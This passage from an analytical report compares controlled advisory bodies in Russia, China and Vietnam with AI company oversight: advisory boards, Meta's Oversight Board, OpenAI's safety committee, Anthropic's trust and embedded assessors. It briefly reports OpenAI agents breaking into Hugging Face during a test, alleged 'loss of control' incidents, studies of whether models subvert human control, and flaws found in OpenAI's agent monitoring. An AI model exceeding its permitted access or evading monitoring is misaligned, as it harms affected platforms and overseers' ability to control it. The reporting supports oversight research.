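- In October 2019 he replaced Fedotov with Valery Fadeyev, a former television presenter and a senior figure in the ruling party. He also removed critics such as the lawyer Pavel Chikov and the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann.
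- In November 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he removed ten more members, including the anti-torture campaigner Igor Kalyapin. One of the new members was Alexander Kots, a pro-war correspondent.

The council still comments on laws, passes on complaints and meets with Putin, usually once a year. Members can bring up problems with prison conditions, medical care or payments to soldiers' families. The council no longer works as a forum for challenging political prosecutions or the war.

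### Where influence stops

In all three countries, controlled bodies seem to have the most influence over local services, technical details and how officials carry out policy. Leaders often lack information on these matters, and they can accept a correction without admitting that anyone else has a right to decide. In Hainan, the departments for water, finance, the environment and agriculture were among the more open to suggestions, especially when members supplied evidence. The public security bureau was generally less open, regardless of the evidence members offered.

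The effect of consultation depends on money and the leadership's priorities as well as the subject. Hainan's poverty office was also among the less receptive departments, although poverty relief is not a forbidden topic. Vietnam's assembly delayed an expensive railway, which was more than a technical detail. But the delay did not threaten the party's hold on power, and the assembly had a formal vote, which an advisory board would lack.

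None of these bodies has had comparable influence over who rules. In March 2018 China's National People's Congress removed the limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi to stay in office. The vote was 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions.

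## External advisory boards at AI companies

AI companies cannot punish critics as the Chinese or Russian government can, and their employees, customers and investors are free to leave. But a company can control a board in the same ways other sponsors can, and few laws require it to seek advice. The five boards compared here were made up of outsiders and could not bind a company.

### Five design choices

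Schuett and colleagues judge each of their five design choices by whether it would help a board protect large numbers of people, and are less concerned with protecting the company from lawsuits or embarrassment.

An advisory board's responsibilities can include advising the directors, overseeing the release of AI systems and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages them, interpreting the company's ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. Just before a release is an especially good time to intervene, because the company can still hold the system back. Helping with risk assessments could backfire if the company's own teams relied on the board and checked less carefully.

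A board can be set up as a separate organisation under contract to the company, or as a committee of the company's employees. A separate organisation is more independent, and the contract can make its decisions binding, though a company that breaks the contract risks only a claim for damages. A committee's members can find information more easily because they work at the company, but senior managers can disband the committee, and members may suffer for opposing a profitable plan. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to create a strong external board, because it would limit the company's power. Most companies in the cases below appointed outsiders without forming a separate organisation for them.

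Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should usually choose the board's first members and that the board should choose later ones. A company that keeps appointing members can gradually change the board's direction. The company should not be able to remove members for their opinions. Senior experts are harder to recruit, but the company's directors may take them more seriously, which matters most for a board that can only advise.

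A board's decision rules can determine whether it acts. If each of 11 members is independently 80% likely to support a warning, a board that requires a simple majority will issue the warning about 99% of the time, while one that requires unanimity will issue it only about 9% of the time. A unanimous warning is harder to dismiss, however. Rules about meetings also matter, because a board cannot respond to an emergency on its own initiative if only the company can call a meeting.

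A board needs money, information and outside expertise. If the company pays the board directly, it can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays into several years in advance. Outsiders depend even more on the company for information, and it can hide the important part of a document in hundreds of pages. Members can get around this by befriending a few well-placed employees, but that takes time, and Schuett and colleagues found no external board that required full-time work.

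These arguments are theoretical, but the boards that companies have set up provide a small, messy test of them.

### Three early boards

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, appointed a panel of unpaid public figures in July 2016 to review its health business. The company was developing Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In April, *New Scientist* had revealed that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, was sharing identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind. The panel was therefore partly a response to a scandal over an agreement that predated it.

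DeepMind's reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, could question staff, spend a budget on outside experts and publish annual reports. In 2017 they criticised DeepMind for involving patients and the public too little, and a security firm they hired found only minor weaknesses in its systems. In their 2018 report, they turned to the larger question of how the business would make money and stay separate from its parent company. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It also disbanded the panel, explaining that it had designed the panel for a British business and that Streams was going global. The reviewers had raised the right problem before the move was announced, but they had no means of affecting the decision.

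Google closed its own council before it gave any advice. On 26 March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year, discuss subjects such as face recognition, and publish a summary. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council, and Google closed it on 4 April.

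Schuett and colleagues take the failure of Google's council as a warning to appoint the first members carefully. But better vetting might not have solved the problem. Google apparently wanted a council that American conservatives would also trust, and a member who helped win that trust could alienate Google's own staff. The staff had no seats on the council, but they forced Google to back down.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, appointed an ethics board in 2018. Each member received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses. With the usual two meetings, the fees came to $15,000 a year. The Policing Project, a group at New York University, did research for the board and drafted its reports, so members did not depend entirely on Axon's staff.

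In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon publicly agreed the same day not to sell face matching for its cameras at that time. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough, so the board's main effect may have been to turn a private business judgment into a public promise, which is harder to abandon quietly.

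In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser, and a majority voted against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools. The board had not reviewed that plan, and members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days, nine of the 11 members resigned and Axon paused the project.

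Axon's pause is the best evidence that any of these boards had influence. The company had publicly committed to a plan, its advisers resigned together, and it reversed course almost at once. Outside critics also attacked the plan, so the resignations were not the only pressure. But neither the members' vote against a smaller version nor their private pleas had stopped Smith.

Axon replaced the board in late 2022 with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which had 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council gives feedback on only a limited number of products. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith described the test as early research, not a product launch. The 2019 promise had applied only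 to sales "at this time", so Axon could argue that it had kept its word. At most, the advice delayed the technology by about six years.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced a council on well-being in October 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) serves as the council's public charter. In it, the company asks members to offer advice, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The members include specialists in child development, psychology and human-computer interaction.

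OpenAI's charter for the advisory board provides for regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but gives members no right to see documents, publish their advice or receive a reply. It doesn't specify how long members serve or who can remove them. OpenAI also states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

OpenAI does credit its advisers with one early effect, making its messages to parents more caring. Before forming the council, it asked some of the future members about parental controls, including which to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The claim is plausible for such a small, well-defined question.

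On the day OpenAI announced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Council members had strong reservations about this "adult mode", but when they met company representatives in January 2026, they learned that OpenAI was going ahead with it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the members were furious and unanimous in their objections. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the adult mode. One feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

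OpenAI had therefore heard the objection and overridden it in private. In early March it postponed the feature, saying other products had priority but it still intended to release adult mode. The *Journal* published its account of the January meeting later that month. Before the end of March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely and discussed dropping it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company now wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

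#### What else could explain the decision

The faulty age checks alone were a good reason for delay, and OpenAI could have discovered the problem without a council. At one point, its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, ChatGPT could have let in as many as 12 million of them. But the faulty checks do not explain why the company also wanted research on emotional attachment, which can harm adults too.

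Employees also raised that concern. Internal documents listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance on the chatbot and the loss of real relationships among the risks. Staff had also helped defeat proposals for pornographic products in 2024, a year before the council existed. Because employees and advisers gave similar warnings, OpenAI's stated reason for waiting doesn't show which group persuaded it.

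Commercial motives could explain the decision even if nobody at OpenAI had moral doubts. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Financial Times* report, investors thought the project offered too little reward for its risk. OpenAI was also shifting its attention to productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. But Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so the commercial case had once looked stronger.

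The council may have helped change that calculation. Once the newspapers had the story, OpenAI could no longer override its advisers in secret, and a launch would have brought the "suicide coach" warning back into the headlines. Investors and employees could cite the opposition of experts the company had chosen. The *Journal* also had internal documents about the risks, so it would probably have published a damaging but weaker story even without the council.

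The first delay came before the *Journal*'s report, so publicity cannot explain it. The newspaper's sources attributed it partly to internal concerns and technical problems. Most likely, these problems delayed adult mode, and the exposure of the council's opposition then made it harder to revive. Nobody has published a message or minutes showing that an executive or investor changed course because of the council, so the evidence of its influence is weak to moderate.

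News reports of the launch named eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six. Departures after such a dispute might be revealing, but people also leave unpaid or part-time posts for ordinary reasons.

### The mathematics advisory group

In 2026, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the physicist Edward Witten and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, and it is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton.

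OpenAI introduced an advisory group on mathematics and AI on 21 September, when it needed to repair its relations with mathematicians. On 8 September it had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter. They argued that AI companies were using unsolved problems to test their models, and could close off lines of research without adding to anyone's understanding. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the day the group was introduced, reported that the model behind the Navier-Stokes solution had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

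#### How independent the members are

WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) credits the company with creating the group, but the members' account differs in ways that matter for their independence. They say the mathematicians whom OpenAI first approached invited the others, and that the company cannot dismiss any of them. They accept no payment and publish their recommendations on their own website. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member from Harvard, said they would advise any AI company that needed it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

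In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, another member, Hairer (2026), wrote that nobody outside the group takes part in its discussions and that the Institute gives it legal, technical and communications support. Members signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Only OpenAI knows everything its unreleased model has done, so it decides what members learn, and the confidentiality requirements may prevent them from repeating some of it.

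Hairer expected AI companies to twist the group's statements for publicity and knew that they could ignore its advice. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies published results if they refused to explain how to do it better. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer, doubted that advising the companies was useful. He argued that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them.

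#### What the group advised and what OpenAI did

AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians for their views. It published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the document explains how companies that continue should publish the results.

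One week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The company said it had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations, according to a post quoted in the French article *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*. The table compares some of the group's advice with the release, using figures from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) and later reporting.

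| The group's advice | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Released results from an unreleased model, and announced three more on 26 October |
| Use a scholarly archive that no AI company controls | Used GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, with procedures for revisions and citations |
| Check proofs with formal software as far as possible | Supplied such checks for 127 of 372 problems, or 34% |
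| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published its reasoning for ten problems, or 3% |
| Explain how many similar problems the model failed to solve and how the company chose them | Disclosed that it had tried 4,000 problems, but not which ones had defeated the model |
| Support people's efforts to understand the results, with independent institutions distributing the money | Promised to fund a series of conferences |

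OpenAI met several of the group's requests at least in part, but paying for conferences is a much smaller step than giving up the research that made them necessary. The group reasonably added practical advice to its objection, since the results already existed. This advice also let OpenAI follow the less demanding recommendations and cite the group's help while disregarding its main request.

In *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from a group whose "central premise" it had ignored. The association is not neutral, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies (The Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). Still, the group's document supports the association's account of the advice.

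OpenAI's earlier conduct gives some idea of what it might have done without the group. In August it announced solutions to ten problems in a blog post and on social media. About 40 mathematicians whom it consulted that month urged it to publish explanatory papers next time, and one of them, Bryna Kra, later said that it had not followed this advice. The October release was more orderly, but OpenAI had supplied a formal check with its Navier-Stokes proof before the group existed, and thousands of mathematicians had signed the open letter. The group is therefore less likely to have influenced the formal checks than the procedures for revisions and the promise of conferences, though those may owe as much to the wider protest.

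On the day of the October release, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the formal check of the Navier-Stokes proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution anyway. The mismatch shows why AGMAI had suggested publishing data that link each written proof to its formal version, which would help readers follow the argument.

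Later that month, OpenAI announced a result on another of the most famous problems, the mathematical basis of Yang-Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a separate committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The physicists wanted to be sure the proof was correct, which is a sensible reason to wait. But the mathematics group had advised companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and OpenAI now had a second committee it could follow instead. At a meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were breaking their promises of openness.

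The group has no say over how fast OpenAI does mathematics or which problems it attempts. Members can object publicly, as they did in their opening request, but they control no money, computers or staff that the company needs, so they can withhold only their cooperation. If all nine publicly stopped cooperating, OpenAI could no longer cite their advice when it released results. That threat gives them some influence while the company wants mathematicians' approval, but very little if it decides it doesn't need that approval.

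### How the five boards compare

The ratings in the last row concern influence on the company's decisions, and the reasons for them are in the accounts above.

| | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | OpenAI's well-being council | Mathematics group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the members?** | DeepMind | Google | Axon, at least at first | OpenAI | Mathematicians whom OpenAI had approached |
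| **What could they see?** | Staff and systems, with help from hired experts | Nothing, because it closed too soon | Plans that Axon shared, with outside research support | Briefings from the company | What OpenAI shared, some of it in confidence |
| **Could they publish?** | Yes | A summary was planned | Yes | The charter gives no such right | Yes, except for confidential information |
| **What did the company refer to them?** | Its health business, but not the later move to Google | Nothing | Face recognition and a police drone trial, but not the school plan | Parental controls and adult mode | How to release results, but not whether to seek them |
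| **What happened?** | The business moved to Google and the panel closed | It closed after nine days | Axon held back face matching until a 2025 test, and paused the drone | OpenAI overrode the advice, then shelved the feature | OpenAI adopted some practical advice and continued the research |
| **How strong is the evidence of influence?** | Weak, and only for minor matters | None | Moderate for the drone, weak for face recognition | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate for the release, none for the pace |

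Axon's board had the clearest effect of these groups, although the company had appointed it and the mathematics group had the most control over its own membership. The drone dispute differed from the others because nine advisers left together over one simple, alarming plan that Axon could still easily cancel. The mathematicians' main request would have required OpenAI to give up a research programme, and their independence did not make that request easier to accept.

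The right to publish also made less difference than one would expect from the charters. DeepMind's reviewers published a clear warning about Google, with no visible effect. OpenAI's council gained power when its advice leaked, which its charter had not provided for. But a leak is a poor substitute for a published report, because members cannot count on their advice being leaked and outsiders learn only what unnamed people remember of it.

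These five boards attracted attention because something went wrong or the company was famous, so they may not be typical. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of a board's design from the effects of the company, the product or the news at the time.

### The missing subject of catastrophic risk

None of the five boards worked on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of death or serious harm to very large numbers of people, for example through an AI-designed biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Schuett and colleagues had such dangers in mind when they listed what a board could do. DeepMind's reviewers worked on patient data and a hospital app, Axon's board on policing, and the mathematicians on scholarly standards. Google's council might have discussed wider dangers, but it never met. The well-being council came closest, because its members worried about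 suicides and ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, but OpenAI asked them about mental health, not about people losing control of a powerful model or using one to build a weapon.

OpenAI handles catastrophic dangers through its Safety and Security Committee, and it signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The record of the five advisory boards is therefore only indirect evidence of how a company would respond to a warning about catastrophe. Such a warning would be more alarming than one about erotica or drones, but it might also apply to the company's most valuable model. A company that dropped an unprofitable feature after its advisers objected might not give up that model.

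## AI company bodies with binding powers or inside access

OpenAI's well-being council privately objected to erotic chats, and the company at first carried on anyway. A company cannot ignore the objections of a body that has the power to decide, and it has more trouble hiding problems from outsiders who can inspect its systems. AI companies have tried both approaches, and the table compares three bodies with formal powers to the outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting in 2026.

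| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints?** | Trustees, after Meta helped to choose the first members | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The trustees in office, after Anthropic chose the first ones | The company chooses the organisation, and may vet its staff |
| **What can it decide?** | Whether a particular post stays up | Whether a release must wait | Who fills a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board | Only what to conclude |
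| **What can it see?** | What Meta supplies about a case | Safety information that goes to the company's directors | Notice of certain major actions | Selected models, records and staff, with more at Anthropic |
| **Who can change the rules?** | Meta, the board and the trustees together | OpenAI's directors, within agreements with two states | Anthropic and the trust together, or a large enough majority of shareholders | The company and the assessor, in each new agreement |
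| **What shows its effect?** | Meta put a time limit on Donald Trump's suspension | Nothing that outsiders can confirm | It has chosen directors | OpenAI says it fixed flaws that assessors found |

### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta's Oversight Board has issued binding rulings in public since January 2021, so it offers the most evidence of what binding powers can achieve, although it has no say over the company's AI models.

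Members of Meta's Oversight Board have strong formal protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it cannot quickly cut off the board's funding. The trustees are not allowed to remove a member because of a ruling, and amending the charter requires the consent of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board. Schuett and colleagues recommend similar protections for AI ethics boards.

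In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension that May but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. In June, Facebook limited the suspension to two years. Facebook might have let Trump back eventually without the ruling, but it changed the penalty only afterward, which is good evidence that the board influenced the decision.

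In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but this recommendation was not binding, and Meta rejected it. The same members had reviewed the same evidence, so the board's formal power probably explains much of the difference, although suspending a prime minister would also have had greater consequences for Meta.

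The Oversight Board's binding rulings cover very few of Meta's decisions. In 2023 users sent the board roughly 400,000 appeals, and it issued 53 decisions. Its wider influence depends on policy recommendations, which Meta can reject but must answer publicly within 60 days. In 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations.

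That figure is an agreement rate and has the usual problems. The board's own staff compile it, partly from what Meta tells them, and a high figure helps justify the board's existence. One of their categories covers recommendations that Meta describes as work it already does.

The board also depends on Meta for information, and its power to issue binding orders did not help it discover the scale of a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In 2021 Facebook told members that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* then revealed that it covered millions of accounts, and the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

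Meta can also change the rules that the board applies. On 7 January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, without first asking the board's opinion. That April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and told it to assess the effects on human rights, but could not restore the old policy. On the same day the board overruled Meta and ordered the removal of three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain.

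In January 2026, at Meta's request, the board took its first case about a permanent account ban. This extended its work beyond single posts to account penalties, which it could only recommend in Hun Sen's case.

### A veto that nobody has seen in use

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a new AI system that it finds unsafe, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members also sat on OpenAI's board, so the committee was a group of directors rather than a panel of outsiders. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024.

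The committee gained some outside protection in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change. In return, OpenAI promised that its decisions about safety and security would put those concerns ahead of financial ones. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, but not on the company's board. The agreement with California lets him attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

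As Myerson's model would predict, OpenAI accepted these checks while it still needed the states' consent. Quietly abolishing the committee would now be harder because two attorneys general could object. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. His appointment added expertise but does not show whether the committee is willing to stop a release.

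Kolter told O'Brien that members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether they had ever done so, because their proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said the commitments could matter a great deal or "just be the words on paper".

Even an unused veto may deter dangerous releases, since managers can fix or drop a release they expect the committee to refuse. But a committee that would never refuse anything would also have no vetoes on record, so outsiders could not tell from such a record whether OpenAI's committee deters anything. The committee could provide better evidence, without revealing secrets, by publishing how often it had asked for delays or extra safeguards.

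OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that in August 2026 the company continued smaller runs but kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Outsiders could not tell from the hold alone whether the committee had demanded it, managers had expected such a demand, or managers had decided on their own.

A veto over releases can also come too late, because an AI system can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet, but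 it concerns the period before the committee's best-known power applies.

### The power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, elects and can remove some of the company's directors, who have the power to block a release. The trust cannot block one itself. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose their successors, so Anthropic has less control over later appointments than most sponsors do. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions that could greatly change the company.

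The trust gained its board seats in stages. It chose Jay Kreps, head of the software firm Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Two more appointments in early 2026 gave its choices a majority on the board.

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust has therefore used its main power in public. But appointing directors is weak evidence of influence over what a company does. Investors might have chosen similar people, and outsiders cannot see how the directors vote or whether they have ever stopped something Anthropic's managers wanted. If managers avoid plans these directors would oppose, the trust's influence will be as hard to see as an unused veto's.

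Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required share rises as the trust gains more control over the board. Anthropic defended this rule as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes. The rule also means the trust stays independent only as long as the largest shareholders accept its powers or disagree about changing them.

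In early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could become the largest public offering ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If each share carried the same vote, thousands of new shareholders would make it harder to assemble the supermajority needed to change the trust. If founders and early investors kept shares with extra votes, a small group might still be able to change it. Investors in a public company may also press directors harder for profit. That pressure would test the trust's choices better than the years when investors were few and mostly sympathetic.

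### The promise of employee-like access

A committee with a veto can still make a bad decision if the company controls what the committee knows. Embedded assessors are meant to reduce that problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, watch models develop during training and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but they cannot order it to do anything.

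On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI called "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that his company would do the same, according to posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

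Closer access has already helped to find problems. During a separate pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research identified weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI might have eventually found the same flaws itself. Specific repairs after a specific report are stronger evidence of influence than a general statement that a company values outside advice, but OpenAI had good reason to want these repairs, and they did not require it to give up a product.

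*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that embarrasses the company without helping attackers.

### What OpenAI offered in November

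On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
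| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from the team on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

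Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what it got. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

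The right to publish a company's refusals gives assessors some protection, because it gives the company a reason to refuse less often. But readers who learn that OpenAI withheld a document still do not know whether it contained a trade secret or evidence of danger.

Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see staff raising concerns with each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' accounts support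 most of the article's description of the terms.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also considered the programme a retreat, according to thezvi. Before he left, one of them had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to, given what Altman had promised. thezvi welcomed the pilot but noted that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules, which was a central purpose of embedding people.

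OpenAI told NPR that the industry did not yet have standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list. OpenAI also plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with more access to models and to information about how test results affect releases.

The lack of standards is a fair reason for caution, particularly at a company that must protect its most powerful models from theft, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and had given METR much broader access a month before OpenAI's announcement.

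### What METR found at Anthropic

Six METR employees have offices, equipment and access to internal systems at Anthropic roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

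Anthropic arrived at these terms after some resistance. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish, though Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the general aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand.

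On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after spending about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff. The work had begun before Amodei's promise, and Anthropic described it as separate from the embedded programme, so it is better evidence about the value of deep access than about the programme's new rules.

Scores on an index that combines many tests of AI ability had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. Outsiders could not have made this estimate by themselves,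 because it relied partly on models that Anthropic had not released.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated how much research was accelerating.

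In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the staff survey was small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the chance that research would speed up before AI could do all of it. The August report's understatement suggests that this criticism had at most a limited effect on what Anthropic told the public.

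Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since faster rivals would increase the risk that METR was studying, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and to identify where they depended on redacted evidence.

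Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on the company's position under that policy and new safety measures. These steps might show METR's influence, but a company that already agreed with its assessor might have taken them anyway. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy had already been crossed. Only Anthropic could act on such an opinion, though METR was free to publish it.

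### Who chooses and pays the assessors

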